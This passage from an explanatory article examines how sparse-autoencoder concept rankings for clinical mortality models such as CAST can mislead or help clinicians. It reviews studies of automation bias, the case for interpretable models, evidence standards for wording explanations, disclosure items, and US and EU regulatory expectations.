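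Physicians can find wrong advice harder to resist when evidence seems to support it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then see a language model's answer with cited sources and decide whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they judged that no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if at least one source seemed to. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the apparent support at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder.

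Mu and Chen propose showing clinicians the top concepts and their ICD-10 codes alongside the risk score. The codes could make the list seem more authoritative, because readers may assume a professional coder has verified them, when a language model picked them from search results.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a test of concept rankings. In it, 39 nurses and physicians reviewed five invented patients whom a model had marked as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They chose the five features that best indicated each patient's high risk, then could revise their choices after seeing each explanation. Attribution scores affected clinicians' trust, understanding and choice of features more than rules or counterfactual examples did. Scores that describe a model therefore changed what clinicians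 thought was important about a patient. The study did not measure whether the revised choices were better, and because every patient was high-risk, it could not show whether the scores helped clinicians spot false alarms.

Acceptance is also a limited measure of success, because greater acceptance of a system's advice helps patients only when the advice is right. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that a clinical explanation increased clinicians' acceptance more than SHAP scores or the result alone did. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. Experience may offer some protection, since in dermatology experiments that the paper cites, experienced physicians resisted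 wrong advice better than lay people, who showed more automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output).

None of these studies tested a ranking of SAE concepts. Mu and Chen call CAST a research-stage framework and leave clinicians' assessment of its lists to future work. A trial could give clinicians a patient's predicted risk alone, with an accurate concept list, or with a list in which some labels are wrong. It would need to include wrong predictions and record the clinicians' decisions as well as their opinions. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* calls this kind of test, in which experts perform real tasks, application-grounded evaluation. It distinguishes this from evaluation by computational measures, such as how closely concept scores match the effects of removing the concepts.

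### The "false hope" argument

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against explaining individual predictions in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). As Basu and colleagues summarise it, explanations produced after the fact do not reliably indicate when a model is wrong.

Even a perfectly faithful concept list may not help a doctor spot a false alarm. Suppose two patients have metastatic cancer and similar notes, and the model gives both a high risk of dying within 30 days, for the same reasons. The two lists look equally convincing, but only one of the patients dies in that time.

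*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions by their frequency, mean and standard deviation, and warns that they may overlap. For a mortality model, an auditor would compare the concept scores of patients the model rated high-risk who died with those of patients it rated high-risk who survived. If the scores are nearly the same, the concept ranking cannot help a doctor recognise false alarms.

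In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models at all and argues for models that people can understand directly. In such a model the explanation is the calculation, as in the pneumonia model, where each feature's contribution was exact. A concept ranking adds its own errors to the model's, because the score is an estimate, the residual has no label and a concept's label may be wrong.

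Clinical notes don't arrive as a short list of readable inputs. The CAST study's nearest equivalent to a model with such inputs is a linear classifier on the summed latents, where each latent's contribution to the logit is exact. It predicted deaths less accurately than CAST, and its inputs still depended on uncertain labels. Another option is to have experts specify the concepts in advance and train the model to predict through them. Lee and colleagues cite a knee X-ray model of this kind that performed significantly better after experts corrected its intermediate predictions. They add that hand-picked concepts do not transfer easily to other tasks, or sometimes even to other datasets.

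Rudin's case is therefore strongest where a readable model performs about as well as an opaque one, and a hospital can test this before choosing between them. The main reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that explanations have another use, which doesn't require them to justify individual predictions.

### Debugging a model and justifying a decision

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Its developers had used many variables from MIMIC-III without selecting them first, and a closer look showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. If the pattern of religious visits changed, the model could mispredict patients' chances of survival and lead staff to act too slowly or intervene unnecessarily.

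An analyst who finds before release that a model's predictions may depend on records of a priest's visits can delete those records from the test data, measure how the predictions change and decide whether to retrain without them. If the predictions turn out not to depend on the visits, the analyst has lost only an afternoon's work. The same finding would be of little use to staff beside one patient's risk score, because they already know that the priest visited and why.

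Mu and Chen propose their scores for both auditors and clinicians. In an audit, averaging scores over many patients can reveal influential latents that the labelling model misread. For individual patients, the scores are meant to give clinicians evidence that an unexplained alert lacks. Mu and Chen mention decisions about escalating life support or starting palliative care, where a misleading entry could change a patient's treatment. The scores could also encourage circular reasoning, because a list with "palliative care" at the top could seem to justify palliative care when it shows only that someone had already mentioned it in the note.

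An auditor benefits from a long list of concepts that includes weak and strangely labelled ones, since each could be a fault to investigate. A clinician needs a short list in which every concept has passed a removal test and had its label checked. Showing a clinician no list may be better than showing an unchecked one.

In debugging, missing a fault is worse than following a false lead. A hospital may release a model because its list is full of sensible clinical terms, even though the model relies on a shortcut that sits in the residual or under a misleading label. Lee and colleagues therefore ask that debugging claims be falsifiable, with a stable unit, a predictable effect and a clear criterion for failure. They argue that many SAE features don't meet this standard because interventions on them affect several behaviours, work inconsistently on similar inputs, or cannot be distinguished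 from interventions on other features. The claim "the model uses the priest's visit" meets it if the analyst states in advance how far the predicted risk should fall when the visit is deleted from the record, and tests this on new records. Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that adjusting latents will fix it, as the failed triage corrections showed.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues grades evidence by the claim it must support. A change in behaviour without adequate controls is weak evidence that a feature plays a role in the model's computation, while a targeted intervention with the predicted effect is moderate evidence. Stronger evidence includes edits to the meaning of the input, control of reconstruction error and tests of alternative routes through the model. The table applies these grades to sentences a report might contain, and adds a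 last row for claims about patients, which the survey does not cover.

| Wording | Evidence it needs | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "This latent is active" | Its activation in this note, with the layer and dictionary | What it represents and whether it affects the prediction |
| "This latent fires on mentions of X" | A label that predicts activation on unseen passages, including close negatives, and fits this latent better than similar ones | Whether it affects the prediction |
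| "Removing it lowers the score" | Exact removal from this note with the residual left in place, and matched random latents to show that the effect is unusual | Which part of the latent's meaning had the effect |
| "The model relied on X" | The evidence above, plus an edit to X in the note, a measure of how much of the effect passes through the latent, and tests of other routes | Whether X affects the patient |
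| "X raises this patient's risk" | A trial, or a study of patients that deals with confounding | How far the average effect applies to this patient |

The last sentence is especially risky because readers can take it to mean that X raised the predicted risk, that patients with X die more often, or that X makes death more likely. Under Lamsiyah and colleagues' standard for predictive claims, showing that patients with X die more often would require at least results on held-out data, and preferably calibration tests and checks for leakage. Writing "raised the predicted risk" takes no more words and avoids the confusion.

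### Rewriting one line

The main CAST table lists "COPD exacerbation (J44.1)" with a score of +0.15, under a heading for concepts that push the prediction towards mortality. An accurate version would be:

> Latent 6730 (TopK SAE, ClinicalBERT, layer 11) raised the mortality logit by an estimated 0.15 on average in the test notes where it was active. A language model labeled it as responding to worsening or new symptoms, but no clinician has checked the label. The example passage mentions fever, pain and drainage.

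If a table has no room for this, "worsening or new symptoms (label unchecked), +0.15" is still better than the name of a disease.

A report on one patient should give that patient's own score and text, not an average like this. Suppose exact removal confirms the +0.4 for COPD exacerbation in the invented example of the 74-year-old woman. Her report could then read: "Removing this latent lowers the predicted risk from 8% to 5.5%. Most of its score comes from the sentence about her worsening breathlessness." A doctor can find that sentence in the note and judge whether the label fits.

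### What a report should disclose

The same questions apply to any published ranking, and the CAST paper answers some of them:

| Item | What to disclose | What Mu and Chen give |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Layer, type of SAE, number of latents and number active per token | All of these |
| Seeds | How many times the SAE and classifier were trained, and which entries recurred | One seed |
| Corpus | The text used to train the SAE, label the latents and rank them | The training and ranking text, with conflicting statements about the printed examples |
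| Contexts | Passages from several activation bands and close negatives, with one passage per patient | One passage for each latent in the longer table |
| Removal checks | Size of errors, agreement on the top entries, group removals and random controls | Correlations and the mean relative error for 30 notes |
| Residual share | The residual's score beside those of the latents | None |
| Omitted latents | The rule for choosing entries, the number left out and the full set of suppressed latents | A stated rule of highest magnitude that the main table does not follow, and eight examples of suppressed latents |

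A patient's list should also include the residual and the omitted latents. The woman's four entries (+0.4, +0.2, +0.1 and −0.5) add up to +0.2. If the other latents add up to −0.9 and the residual contributes +0.7, two extra lines would show that each has a larger net effect than the named concepts combined. The line for the other latents should give separate positive and negative subtotals, because the scores cancel when added.

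Reports also need to state the units and the baseline. Brown and colleagues displayed their scores in standard deviations, so one oxygen reading raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average entry did. These units show which entry has the largest score, but not whether it changed the risk by one percentage point or twenty. Their baseline was the median of 100 patients from the training data, and a different baseline could have changed the scores.

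Disagreement among reviewers about a label is informative. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes a latent that is active on chest pain, troponin and the ST segment, a part of the heart tracing. One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina", two diagnoses that differ in whether heart muscle has died. The article recommends keeping every reviewer's label and reporting how well the reviewers agree. A concept ranking could then show both labels instead of only the one most reviewers chose.

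### What US and EU rules ask of explanations

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration interprets the act in its guidance on decision support. One condition for exemption is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A latent's number and an unchecked label would be a poor basis for this review, but a clinician can check a quoted passage from the patient's note. A mortality score might still not qualify, because the act sets other conditions.

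For software that counts as a device, Basu and colleagues cite the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. They describe it as emphasising transparency throughout a product's life and expecting clinicians to be able to identify a model's errors. Clinicians in the Jabbour trial could not reliably do this, even with explanations that showed the fault.

The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by Basu and colleagues, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". It also calls for the people who oversee these systems to remain aware of automation bias. A concept ranking could help users detect problems by exposing a model's reliance on templates or placeholders. But plausible concept names could also worsen automation bias by making clinicians more willing to accept a wrong prediction, so a hospital would need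 to test the ranking's effect on their decisions before counting it as a safeguard.
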